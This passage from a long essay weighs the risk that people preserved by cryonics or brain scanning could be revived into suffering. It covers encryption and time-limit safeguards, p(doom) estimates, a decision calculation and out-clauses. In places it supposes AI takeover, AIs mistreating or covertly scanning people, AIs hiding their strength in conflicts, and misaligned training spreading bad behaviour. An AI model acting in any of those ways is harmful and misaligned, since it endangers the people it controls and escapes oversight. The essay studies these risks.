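An automatic time limit would help in cases of neglect. The emulation could stop after 30 days of its own time unless the person agreed to continue. At 1,000 times normal speed, those 30 days would take about 43 minutes in the outside world. If a careless owner left the emulation running over a weekend, the person would lose at most a month. A hostile owner could remove the limit or fake the person's agreement.

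Limits on copying are harder to enforce, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Sandberg notes that an emulation might never find out that somebody had copied it, and that its personal safety would depend on computer security. A law could require the person's consent for every copy, and inspectors could check the large data centres where most emulations would presumably run, but neither measure would restrain an AI that had taken control of the world.

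Encryption depends less on one party's goodwill. Someone could encrypt a scan and divide the key among five organisations, so that any three could unlock it together. If each has an independent 10% chance of betraying the person, the chance that at least three do is under 1%. But if each has a 30% chance of losing its part of the key over the centuries, there is a 16% chance that nobody can ever run the scan.

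Once the emulation is running, an ordinary computer holds it in readable form, so the operator can copy it. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow to run anything like a brain. Special hardware could erase its contents if someone tampered with it, but people designing it today could not be confident that it would keep out a much more capable AI.

None of these measures protects a brain that nobody has scanned yet. Anyone who has the brain and the technology to read it can make a scan with no encryption, time limit or exit command. The person in storage depends on the goodwill of whoever makes that scan, unless an out-clause has already ended the preservation.

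## Why estimates of the likelihood differ

Informed people differ widely on how likely it is that whoever ends up with the stored brains would mistreat the people uploaded or revived from them. Some think a worse-than-death future is too unlikely to be worth discussing, while others have made a career of trying to prevent large-scale suffering. They are often estimating the likelihood of different events. They also disagree about how AI will develop, and some are frightened of the subject or avoid it.

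Someone can treat an outcome as a leading concern without thinking it likely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the usual formula for the expected loss from an event, which is its probability multiplied by the average loss if it happens. Suppose two people agree that extinction has a 10% chance and something worse has a 0.1% chance, but disagree about how bad the worse outcome would be. If one considers it 1,000 times as bad as extinction, its expected loss is ten times that of extinction. If the other considers it only twice as bad, the expected loss from extinction is 50 times that of the worse outcome.

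### What people are estimating

The careers charity 80,000 Hours gives two very different answers in *‘S-risks’*, depending on how s-risks are defined. It says the future will very likely contain at least some suffering, potentially far more than Earth has seen so far, especially if many more individuals exist. But it guesses that outcomes worse than human extinction have a "very low" likelihood, much lower than extinction itself. It gives no number for either estimate.

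In his 2018 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Sotala distinguished three outcomes that people might have in mind. In an astronomical suffering outcome, some part of the population suffers so terribly that the total exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. Most people could still be happy, as in his example of one galaxy full of people in terrible pain and 500 galaxies of happy ones. In a net suffering outcome, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time, and in a pan-generational net suffering outcome, they do so over the whole of history. Someone could, without contradiction, think an astronomical suffering outcome fairly likely and a pan-generational one very unlikely.

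These differences may explain an apparent change of opinion at one organisation. Sotala said in the interview that some of his colleagues at the Foundational Research Institute thought extreme suffering might be more likely than extinction, though he added that this depended on many assumptions. The institute later became the Center on Long-Term Risk, whose beginner's guide says that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. Opinion there may have changed, but both statements could also be true, because the guide's claim covers only the worst s-risks.

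Sotala's definitions all concern whole populations. A person considering preservation wants to know the risk to one life, but the answer still depends on which outcomes they count and when they ask. As an invented example, suppose 5% of people in storage are eventually revived, 2% of those revived have a life worse than death, and one in 1,000 of those lives comes close to the worst possible. People who agree on these figures could still give different estimates of the danger. Someone asking about people who have already been revived would put it at 2%. Someone asking on behalf of a person about to sign up would put it at 0.1%, or at one in a million if they counted only lives close to the worst possible.

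### Published estimates

Most published estimates are about extinction or other permanent disasters. Researchers often quote p(doom), a person's own estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" can mean extinction, the permanent loss of human control or the collapse of civilisation, and there is no standard method for estimating p(doom).

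*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest set of answers, from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The worst outcome respondents could choose was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", so anyone who feared something worse than extinction would have had to count it there. Other questions combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which could describe people living comfortably under an AI's control or people living in misery.

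An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects several other figures, including the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus and estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who expects that people won't build unfriendly systems. The paper describes Ord's figure as a probability of extinction, but Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, which also includes a permanent collapse or a dystopia with no way out.

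| Source | Date | Event and conditions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of Sotala's colleagues, in the Future of Life Institute interview | 2018 | Extreme suffering on a vast scale, given "a lot of assumptions" | Perhaps more probable than extinction |
| Sotala, in the same interview | 2018 | Suffering on a vast scale, if a superintelligence runs the world | Plausible, but no real estimate possible |
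| Center on Long-Term Risk | 2023 | The worst s-risks | Much less likely than extinction |
| 80,000 Hours | Undated | Outcomes worse than extinction | Very low, and much lower than extinction |
| AI researchers, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 2023 | An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming AI that outperforms people at every task | 38% of respondents gave at least 10% |
| The same survey | 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment caused by AI, in three wordings | 41.2% to 51.4% of respondents gave more than 10% |
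| Metaculus users, in *The Economics of p(doom)* | March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100, from any cause | 5% on average, including about 3 percentage points from AI |
| Ord, in the same paper | 2020 | Existential catastrophe over about a century | One in six, including about one in ten from AI |
| LeCun, in the same paper | Not given | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | Below 0.01% |

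None of these estimates is about revived or emulated people. The four that deal with vast suffering or outcomes worse than extinction contain no numbers. The 2020 forum guesses put numbers on such outcomes, but only for the case of a reversed sign.

A high p(doom) is therefore a poor measure of the danger to someone in storage. A person who becomes more convinced that AI will be indifferent to people should consider extinction more likely and a terrible revival less likely.

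### One precise failure or many possible ones

People who give very low estimates usually stress how many specific things have to go wrong. An AI has to gain control of the brains, want living people and not just their atoms, and then mistreat them without letting them end it. Very few possible goals would lead to all of that. The Center on Long-Term Risk also mentions the lack of direct evidence as a reason to think s-risks are improbable.

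People who give higher estimates reply that several separate routes could lead to a bad outcome. An AI might harm minds as a side effect of its work, or narrowly miss the values its makers intended. A cruel ruler might use an AI to harm them, people might want to punish the dead, or powerful AIs might harm emulations in a conflict with one another. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that most of the deliberate routes have some precedent.

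The two arguments fit into a single calculation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a person's brain survives in a usable state until someone can revive it, and that there are five independent routes to disaster. Each route requires three further things to go wrong, each with a one in five chance. The chance of disaster by any one route is then 10% × 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5, or 0.08%, and the chance of disaster by at least one of the five is about 0.4%, or one in 250.

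Small differences of opinion about each step change the result greatly. If each of the three things has a chance of one in 20 instead, the total for all five routes falls to about one in 16,000. If each has an even chance, the total rises to about one in 20. These totals differ by a factor of nearly 800, even though both calculations use the same number of steps, the same number of routes and the same chance that the brain survives.

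Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also make the danger look too small if the steps are related. An AI that has revived someone probably wants something from them, so it may be far more likely than an AI chosen at random to refuse to let them stop. The probability of each step should assume that the earlier steps have happened.

The combined probability of the routes is limited because every route depends on the brain surviving. If the brain has a 10% chance of surviving, the total cannot exceed 10%, even with a hundred routes. The routes may also exclude one another. An indifferent AI that cleared the storage site would rule out all of them.

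### How much motives matter

Another reason for optimism, according to 80,000 Hours, is that agents in general seem to seek happiness and avoid suffering. Future societies should therefore have strong reasons to prevent terrible outcomes, and plenty of people will be working towards very good ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly acknowledges that any given intelligent agent is unlikely to have increasing suffering as a goal.

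Sotala replies that much of the suffering in history came from people who did not want to cause it. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he says that better ships made the transatlantic slave trade possible, and better farming methods let people keep huge numbers of animals in terrible conditions. He sees no consistent trend towards less suffering as technology improves. He thinks the outcome depends on whether the incentives of those in power happen to favour actions that cause less suffering.

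A good future may also be harder to achieve than a bad one. It may need justice, freedom, beauty and friendship as well as happiness, and losing any one of them could spoil it. Intense suffering on a large scale might need only one thing to go wrong. 80,000 Hours mentions this objection in a footnote and credits DiGiovanni with discussing it. The objection is strongest for suffering that comes as a side effect, because the ease of causing suffering doesn't give anyone a reason to cause it deliberately.

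The argument from motives works best against the most extreme outcomes. A system that causes suffering by accident will cause as much as its work requires, and has no reason to make it worse. Somebody has to aim for a life close to the worst possible one to bring it about. A somewhat bad future can come about without anyone aiming for it, and may be about as likely as a somewhat good one.

The argument is also more reassuring for preserved people than for minds in general, because purpose-built minds would probably experience most of the accidental suffering. A person could therefore regard digital suffering as one of the world's most important problems and still think that choosing preservation adds very little to their own risk.

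### Where the AI comes from

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky used Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, to debate how advanced AI would arrive. Yudkowsky thought that a small project might find the right design for an AI, which might then improve its own program so quickly that it overtook everyone else within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements spread across the economy, which would make it hard for any project to get far ahead.

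This dispute matters because the danger depends on how close the AI's concerns are likely to be to ours. If Yudkowsky was right, an AI designed from scratch would probably be indifferent to people, so extinction would be a serious danger but revival into terrible conditions would be rare.

If emulations came first, as Hanson thought they might, an AI descended from them would start with human motives. It might feel pity, loyalty or curiosity towards a person from the past, but it might also hate them or enjoy having power over them. People in storage would be more likely to be revived, which raises the chance of both a good life and a bad one. How these minds treated the revived would depend on whose brains people had emulated first and how competition had changed the emulations since.

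The leading AI systems don't fit either picture well. They are not copies of anyone's brain, but they learned from human writing and can pick up a human villain's manner when training goes wrong. Several companies have built systems of similar ability, which is closer to what Hanson expected. None of this rules out a later sudden leap of the kind Yudkowsky described.

Someone who formed an opinion in 2008 by imagining an AI built from scratch still has some reason to raise their estimates of both good and bad revivals and lower their estimate of indifference. How much to change them is a matter of judgement, because the villainous models have shown little sign of lasting goals.

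An AI could also develop a wish to harm others without copying it from people. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that training may select for such a wish, much as evolution selected for spite. Suppose training pits two agents with 10 points each against one another and keeps whichever finishes with more. If one agent gives up 1 point to destroy 3 of its rival's, it wins 9 to 7, although both have lost points. After many such rounds, the surviving agents might value hurting rivals for its own sake.

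Developers could remove this incentive by rewarding each agent only for its own points. This kind of spite would also be directed at competitors, and a person in storage isn't competing with anyone. The habit would be more dangerous if it spread to everyone the AI dealt with, as GPT-4o's bad advice on car maintenance spread to other subjects.

### One powerful AI or several

The fate of people in storage depends on a single set of goals if one AI controls the world, but if several do, it depends partly on how they interact. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats conflict between AIs as a possible cause of s-risks in its own right.

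Two AIs can end up fighting even when a deal would leave both better off, because they disagree about who would win. Suppose both want the same 100 units of resources, and a fight would use up 10 units of each one's own. If both know that the first AI would win 60% of the time, the first expects to gain 50 units from fighting and the second expects to gain 30. Any split that gives the first AI between 50 and 70 units is better for both than fighting. But if the first believes it would win 80% of the time and the second believes it would win 60% of the time, the first will accept no less than 70 units and the second no less than 50. Satisfying both would take 120 units, so they fight.

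Capable AIs would have a reason to avoid such mistakes, and optimists expect them to succeed, perhaps by letting each other inspect their programs. Pessimists point out that an AI may gain by hiding its strength, and that neither side may be able to guarantee that it will keep an agreement. Human governments also have good reasons to avoid wars, but they still fight them.

A fight between AIs might not involve preserved people at all. Having several powerful AIs makes it more likely that at least one would want to harm or exploit preserved people, but also that at least one would want to protect them. Two people who both expect competing AIs could therefore draw opposite conclusions about the danger.

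### Fear and avoidance

Detailed stories can seem more probable than they are. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though an invasion followed by a suspension cannot be more likely than a suspension for any reason.

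A story about hostile AI may seem more believable than a vague worry if it explains who the AI is, why it wants a particular person and how it prevents them from escaping, but every added detail makes that exact story less likely. A frightened reader may also return to the story so often that it comes to feel familiar, and mistake that familiarity for evidence. Someone who has thought about a scenario for a hundred hours has learned nothing new about its probability unless they found new arguments or facts.

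Listing many routes to such an outcome can inflate estimates of its likelihood. People find it hard to tell a chance of one in 100 from a chance of one in 100,000, and may write down 1% for anything they cannot rule out. If they do this for ten routes, the total comes to nearly 10%, without evidence for any of the individual figures.

Researchers' reasons for studying extreme suffering can bias their estimates of how likely it is. Many of them chose the subject because the outcome would be so bad, and then looked for ways it could happen. Someone looking for such ways will probably find more of them than someone looking for obstacles.

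Discomfort leads other people to dismiss the risk, because the subject is unpleasant and anyone who takes it seriously risks frightening others or sounding absurd. Avoidance can backfire, as Yudkowsky's ban on discussing Roko's basilisk did. When sceptics dismiss a danger without giving reasons, a worried reader can't tell whether the sceptics found a flaw in the argument or never looked at it.

80,000 Hours believes that fewer than 50 people work explicitly on reducing s-risks, and says this neglect makes it hard to know how likely s-risks are. Its low estimate is therefore a guess by people who mostly work on other problems, while the higher estimates come mostly from people who chose to work on s-risks.

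A similar pattern appears in the wider debate about AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites research by Severin Field, who found that experts' disagreement about doom partly follows how familiar they are with the main ideas in AI safety. If learning about those ideas makes people more worried, experts who have never studied them are probably too relaxed. But if people who are already worried are more likely to study them, the other experts' lack of worry is weaker evidence of what they would think after doing so.

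## Whether the risk is a reason to refuse preservation

People have to decide about preservation before anyone can settle these disagreements, because preservation has to begin soon after death.

### The bet and the trap

Supporters of cryonics often describe it as a bet with little to lose, because a preserved person will either get more life or stay dead, as they certainly would without preservation. *The case for cryonics* (Moen, 2015) argues that even a small chance of success can make cryonics rational when the alternative is certain death. The Prindle Institute's *The Pascal's Wager of Cryopreservation* compares this reasoning with Pascal's argument that people should bet on God's existence because they gain everything if they are right and lose nothing if they are wrong.

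In *Cryonics*, another essay for the same institute, the philosopher Daniel Story (2022) replies with what he calls the Trap Objection. He argues that revival could leave a person in a trap, meaning an outcome worse than death that they cannot end. Some people with late-stage Alzheimer's disease are already in this position. Revival could lead to a trap even without a hostile AI. A preserved person might wake with irreversible dementia, or in an unfamiliar society that forbids suicide and can enforce the ban. Researchers might refuse to let a rare specimen from the past die, or a company might keep an emulation running because it made money.

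| | Never revived | Revived to a good life | Revived into a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse preservation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose preservation | 0 | Gain | Loss |

The odds matter once a trap is a serious possibility. If the outcome in the last column were impossible, preservation would never be worse than refusal and would sometimes be better, so people could choose it without knowing the odds.

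Robert Ettinger's answer to people who feared they would dislike the future was that they could kill themselves or go back into the freezer. In a *Cryonics* journal article that develops the earlier essay, Story (2024) points out that this doesn't help anyone who is trapped, and that even people who are free to die may be miserable and still unwilling to kill themselves. He also doubts that a morally advanced society would be a complete safeguard. A virtual world might ban suicide for reasons that are sound for its ordinary residents, and the ban might trap the few people from our century who could not adapt.

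In his essay, Story concludes that refusing preservation is arguably the safer and better option, since nobody knows how likely a trap is or how bad the most likely ones would be. Refusing may well be safer, but it doesn't follow that it is better. People can be wary of a bet because they don't know the odds, but that doesn't make it a bad bet. In his article, Story says only that preservation carries some risk. Preservation might still be a good gamble, but its supporters have to argue that traps are unlikely instead of assuming it.

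Some supporters of preservation accept that they need to address this risk. In *Cryonics for all?*, Thau (2020) asks whether governments should pay for preservation, encourage it or even require it, and argues for promoting it. She thinks the most serious objection to her view is that revivers might inflict suffering, ahead of objections about cost, overpopulation and personal freedom.

### How much exposure preservation adds

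Refusing preservation protects a person only in futures where someone who could not otherwise have reached them gets hold of their preserved brain and mistreats them. A dangerous AI that arrives while the person is still alive could scan them whether or not they had signed up for preservation.

One cryonics member argues that an unfriendly AI would probably prefer living people. Preservation damages brain structures that the AI would have to reconstruct, which is unlikely to be easier than scanning an intact brain. An AI that wanted human minds would have billions of living people to choose from, and might never develop a way to revive preserved ones. This argument no longer applies if the AI wants someone from our century and everyone who lived in it has died.

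Preservation makes the most difference to people who die before powerful AI exists. Suppose a young person has an 80% chance of living to see it and an old person has a 20% chance. Preservation can affect the young person's prospects in only 20% of futures, but the old person's in 80%, so the old person takes on about four times as much extra risk. They also have about four times as much to gain, because someone who is alive when ageing becomes curable doesn't need reviving. Age therefore affects how much a person could gain or lose from preservation much more than it affects whether preservation is worth the risk.

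A preserved person also cannot respond if AI development goes badly, whereas living people could campaign against it, change their own arrangements or, in the extreme, choose to die before anyone could scan them. This advantage may be small, because an AI that wanted to scan people would be foolish to announce it in time for them to prevent it, unless it was using the threat to bargain. Anyone who tried to anticipate the scanning would be guessing, and nothing known today would justify a step as drastic as choosing to die.

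Some supporters add that the same worry would count against any medicine that keeps people alive until powerful AI arrives. Someone who takes malaria tablets might also live long enough to encounter a hostile AI, yet hardly anyone would refuse the tablets for that reason. The comparison is imperfect, because the tablets can also give people decades of ordinary life, while preservation can benefit them only in a future that nobody can foresee.

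Refusing preservation might not guarantee that a person stays dead. Some people think a sufficiently advanced AI could rebuild a person from letters, photographs, recordings, DNA and other people's memories. Nobody knows how to do this, and such records leave out most of what a brain contains. Many different minds would fit the same records equally well, so the AI would have to guess the rest.

Whether the result would be the person who died depends on what makes someone the same person. If close similarity in memory and personality is enough, then with very good information or a lot of luck, a reconstruction might be that person. If a mind must also descend from the original brain by an unbroken chain of causes, a reconstruction based on guesswork is a new person with a similar personality, whereas an emulation made from a scan might still be the original. People who think records are enough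 have less to fear from preservation, because on their view they could be reconstructed without it, but they also have less reason to pay for it.

### The share of bad revivals and the overall chance

People who agree about every possible future can still disagree about which probability should guide the decision. Suppose someone is revived in 1,000 out of 1,000,000 equally likely futures, and 700 of those revivals are terrible. The chance of a terrible revival is 0.07% overall, but 70% if the person is revived.

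An unusual argument for preservation relies on the first figure. If someone refuses preservation and says they never want to come back, an AI that respects their wishes will leave them dead. Only an AI that ignores their wishes would rebuild them from records, and an AI like that may well treat them badly in other ways. Refusing therefore makes any revival that still happens more likely to be terrible.

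The following comparison uses the figures above for someone who refuses, and invented figures for someone who chooses preservation.

| Out of 1,000,000 futures | Refuses preservation | Chooses preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Revivals | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Terrible revivals | 700 | 1,500 |
| Terrible share of revivals | 70% | 3% |
| Overall chance of a terrible revival | 0.07% | 0.15% |

Choosing preservation makes a revival far more likely to be good, but it also more than doubles the chance of a terrible life. That chance matters to somebody deciding today, because they have not been revived and their choice affects whether they ever will be. People who defend the first figure reply that only the revivals should count, because nobody experiences the futures in which they stay dead. Somebody whose aim is to avoid a terrible life should still refuse, because refusing prevents 800 of the terrible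 revivals.

Looking only at the share can also lead to absurd choices. Suppose someone will die in ten minutes, and their well-being until then will be −5,000 units a minute. They can choose to live for another ten trillion years at −4,999 units a minute. The extra years would improve their average very slightly, but almost anyone would refuse them because they would add immense suffering. This example averages over time, whereas the argument about revival averages over futures, but in both cases the average can improve while total suffering grows.

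Some defenders of the first figure appeal to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe keeps splitting into branches. They argue that each branch containing a particular person is a tiny and shrinking fraction of the whole, and that people rightly ignore this when they make decisions, so only proportions among the surviving branches matter. The reply is that every branch that follows from the present is still one of the person's futures. Together these branches add up to the same total as before, so people who disregard the splitting are not ignoring any loss.

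A commenter in *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?* drew the opposite practical conclusion from a similar picture. They thought that signing up for cryonics would mean surviving in worlds where very few people do, whereas refusing would mean surviving in worlds where something else saves nearly everyone. If there were no multiverse, they would have had no major objection to signing up. But refusing does not make the better worlds more common, and only removes the commenter's chance of survival in worlds where preservation would have saved them.

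### A break-even calculation

Suppose preservation adds a chance p of a good second life and a chance q of a terrible one. G is how much better the good life is than staying dead, and B is how much worse the terrible one is. Leaving aside the price, preservation is worth choosing if

p × G > q × B

or, put another way, if B/G is less than p/q. With invented chances of 4% for a good revival and 0.04% for a terrible one, p/q is 100. Preservation is then worth choosing unless the terrible life is more than 100 times as bad as the good life is good. If it is 50 times as bad, the bet is worth 0.02G on average. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the bet is worth −0.36G.

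Only the risk that preservation adds should count in this calculation. If a person has a 0.03% chance of a terrible life without preservation and a 0.04% chance with it, q is 0.01% and the threshold rises to 400.

A change in the overall chance of revival does not affect the threshold if good and terrible revivals keep the same proportions. If revival were ten times as likely, p and q would both be ten times as large and the threshold would still be 100. The decision does depend on the proportion of terrible revivals among those that preservation adds. In the earlier table, preservation adds 48,200 good revivals and 800 terrible ones, so the threshold is about 60.

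The chance of revival matters more once the price is included. Story puts the price of cryonics at $80,000 or more, which people usually cover with life insurance. In the forum post *I will not sign up for cryonics*, the writer refuses to pay $30 a month to have their head preserved, partly because one cryonics supporter had put the chance of success at about 15%. The post doesn't mention mistreatment, and treats death as the end of suffering. One person who replied guessed that the chance was 35%, based on a 50% chance that AI would leave humanity in a condition that allowed revival and a 70% chance that the brain and the storage would hold up. If the price of preservation is worth as much to someone as 1% of a good second life, the threshold given by the invented chances above falls from 100 to 75.

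A terrible life could also last much longer than a good one, but length favours refusal only if terrible lives tend to last longer. In Story's example of a trapped emulation, a virtual world runs for 50 years at 1,000 times normal speed, so the person experiences 50,000 years. If each bad year were as bad as a good year was good, that life would be 500 times as bad as a good second life of 100 years would be good. But a good life as an emulation could run just as fast and last just as long, and people who enjoy their lives would have good reason to prolong them.

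G is also hard to estimate because the future could change what a person values. Story argues that living in the distant future would probably be what philosophers call a transformative experience, one that teaches people things they could not have known beforehand and changes what they want. Someone living in 400 BCE could not have judged whether life in the United States today would suit them. A preserved person might come to love a world that would dismay them now, or fail to value the things they had looked forward to. Story allows that a person could still sensibly choose preservation out of curiosity about the future and who they would become in it.

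### Giving suffering more weight

In the calculation so far, a unit of suffering exactly cancels a unit of happiness, an assumption many people reject. With the invented chances, someone who gives suffering ten times as much weight would refuse preservation if the terrible life were more than ten times as bad as the good one was good. Someone who sees little value in extra years would also have a lower threshold, because G would be small.

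Some people believe that no amount of happiness can make up for the most extreme suffering. For them, any added chance of such suffering is enough reason to refuse preservation, however likely a good life is. But anyone who followed this rule consistently would also have to refuse ordinary medicine if living longer added even a tiny chance of such suffering, and most people would take that as a reason to doubt the rule.

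A similar rule is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. It favours refusing preservation if refusal guarantees that the person stays dead. If an AI could scan the person while they were alive or rebuild them from records, the worst case is the same either way and the rule favours neither option.

People may also accept a risk for themselves but think it wrong to force it on someone who has refused. If a government followed Thau's most ambitious suggestion and required preservation for 100 million people, then at the invented chances, on average, four million would get good second lives and 40,000 would get terrible ones.

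### Whether tiny probabilities should count

Multiplying probabilities by stakes goes wrong when the stakes have no limit. In the thought experiment that gave Pascal's mugging its name, a stranger demands $10 and threatens to use magical powers to harm a billion people if you refuse. You put the chance that this is true at one in a trillion, so on average paying would save only a thousandth of a person from harm. The stranger then raises the number to a billion trillion people. Your probability estimate would have to fall a trillionfold to keep the expected harm the same. Anyone who always acts on the result of the multiplication can therefore lose their money to a stranger who threatens enough people.

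Someone who describes ever longer and worse lives after revival can put a worried reader in the same position. Story separates idle possibilities, which no evidence supports, from live ones. His example of an idle possibility is that we live in a computer simulation whose makers intend to punish people for choosing cryonics. We could just as easily imagine makers who reward them, and we have no reason to think either is more likely. The possibility that future researchers might harm a revived person to learn about the past is live, because people have been willing to harm others when it was useful to them.

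People can use this test to choose which scenarios to think about, but not to decide how much weight to give them. Story also considers the trapped emulation a real possibility, partly because technology companies already run virtual worlds that some people find unbearably tedious. But people can leave those worlds, so they are weak evidence that a company will one day imprison people in one.

Another approach is to ignore any chance below a certain level, such as one in a million. That limit should apply to the combined chance of a terrible revival, because someone could divide a danger into scenarios that each fall below it. For example, a chance of one in 100,000 could consist of 100 separate scenarios with a chance of one in 10 million each, and ignoring every scenario would mean ignoring the whole danger. On the invented figures, the combined chance is 0.04%, or one in 2,500. People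 regularly insure against less likely events, so anyone who accepted such a figure could not dismiss the risk as Pascal's mugging.

A third approach is to assume a limit on how bad an outcome can be. If the worst possible life is at most 1,000 times as bad as a good second life is good, a one-in-a-million chance of it subtracts at most 0.001G, much less than the 0.04G added by a 4% chance of a good life. Accepting such a limit is a value judgment, and people who believe that suffering adds up without limit will reject it.

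Arguments based on the hope of revival need the same discipline. Story reports that the bioethicist David Shaw called the potential benefits of cryonics "virtually infinite", so that any non-trivial chance of success would justify the bet. The same reasoning gives infinite weight to a smaller chance of an endless bad life, and the sum of an infinite positive value and an infinite negative one is undefined. Critics made a similar objection to Pascal's original wager, arguing that believing in God for selfish reasons might send a person to hell.

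### Instructions to end preservation

The 2015 discussion began with a proposal to reduce the danger while keeping the chance of a good revival. Before preservation, a person would write an out-clause listing the circumstances in which they wanted the organisation to end their preservation, for example if an unfriendly AI was about to appear or a dictator's army was about to take over the world. The proposer accepted that this could not eliminate the danger.

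One participant objected that in the worst futures, the people or machines in control would not care about anyone's instructions. The proposer answered that the organisation would act earlier, when events suggested such a future was too likely. The participant agreed this would help, but pointed out that an AI that suddenly turned against people would leave no time to act.

An out-clause can also destroy someone who would have had a good life. Suppose the chances without one are again 4% for a good revival and 0.04% for a terrible one. An organisation that reads the warning signs fairly well ends preservation in half of the futures that would have been terrible and, by mistake, in a tenth of those that would have been good. The chances fall to 3.6% and 0.02%. Giving up 0.4 percentage points of good revival to avoid 0.02 points of terrible revival is worthwhile only if the terrible life is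 more than 20 times as bad as the good one is good. With the clause, preservation is worth choosing as long as the terrible life is less than 180 times as bad, up from 100 times without it, so the clause might persuade some people who would otherwise refuse.

If takeovers are usually sudden, the organisation might act in time in only 5% of the terrible futures. If the rate of false alarms stayed the same, the clause would be worth having only for someone who thought the terrible life was more than 200 times as bad as the good life was good, and that person would do better to refuse preservation altogether. An out-clause is therefore useful only if a warning is likely and somebody can recognise it.

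Warnings are hard to define decades ahead. An instruction to act when "unfriendly AI is imminent" might have seemed clear in 2015, but people now disagree about whether that condition already holds. One participant in the 2015 discussion worried that organisations would misread such instructions, and that vague wording would invite corruption, as vague laws do. An organisation short of money might have an incentive to decide that a client's conditions had been met. The participant was still about 65% sure that the benefits outweighed these problems, but admitted this was an intuition. Another pointed out that after thousands of years there might be nobody who could read the language of the instructions.

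Existing contracts offer little help. Alcor, one of the largest cryonics organisations, promises in its *General Terms and Conditions for Cryopreservation Membership* to make good-faith efforts to follow members' choices, but keeps "sole and absolute discretion" over whether to do so. It can change the agreement with 30 days' written notice, which a member in storage could not read or answer. Members also agree not to sign any other document, including a will, that might impede Alcor's procedures. Those procedures include keeping the remains in storage, so a separate instruction to thaw the body would probably break the agreement. One person who asked Alcor about thawing people after a particular event, such as an advance in AI, recalls that it refused.

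Even a willing organisation might not survive long enough. A commenter under Song's post observed that some foundations last more than a thousand years, but many institutions do not last a century. A client could leave the decision to someone they trusted, but would then need a reliable way to replace that person every few decades.

Changes in the law could also block an out-clause. Alcor's terms call a preserved member's body "human remains", and the legal scholars Mullock and Romanis describe people entrusting their "remains" to cryonics companies. A future government might classify preserved people as patients, which would protect them much better against neglect and sale, but ending their preservation could then count as killing them.

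One participant in 2015 also raised an ethical objection, comparing an out-clause to assisted suicide for someone who is not terminally ill or in pain. They argued that a person with only a vague idea of the future cannot give informed consent. Another participant thought that knowing the probabilities should be enough for consent, but someone replied that nobody knows them. An unexpected benefit might also outweigh the disaster named in the clause. One commenter imagined a nuclear war whose survivors had all become telekinetic, which no client would have considered when writing their instructions.

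### Waiting for better conditions

Another participant suggested asking to be revived later instead of asking for preservation to end. If the world is in a bad state, the organisation keeps the person in storage until conditions improve. If they never improve, the storage will probably fail eventually and the person will stay dead. If the organisation wrongly judges the world to be bad, it can still revive the person later, which it could not do after thawing them.

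Such conditions are easier to attach than an out-clause. Alcor members can record when and how they want to be revived, although Alcor does not guarantee that anyone will follow their wishes. Someone might ask not to be revived until emulations have a legal right to stop running. *The Future of Death* suggests that people may also want to say whether they would still want to be revived if an examination showed that too little of their memory and personality had survived.

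Waiting is especially useful if the outcome of AI development will be clear before revival becomes possible. A person who replied to *I will not sign up for cryonics* expected humanity to be either extinct or living under some lasting arrangement before anyone woke a preserved person. Friendly revivers could then judge the world as it was, instead of relying on the client's decades-old forecast.

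The longer a brain is stored, the more likely it is that funding problems, equipment failure or politics will destroy it. If the chance is 0.2% each year, waiting another century means about an 18% chance of losing the brain. A request to wait also doesn't protect against an AI or owner that takes the brain and ignores the request. Deferral gives most of the protection needed by someone who mainly fears waking too early, in a careless or unsettled society. Protection against a hostile takeover would require the organisation to destroy the brain first, and it might act too late or by mistake.
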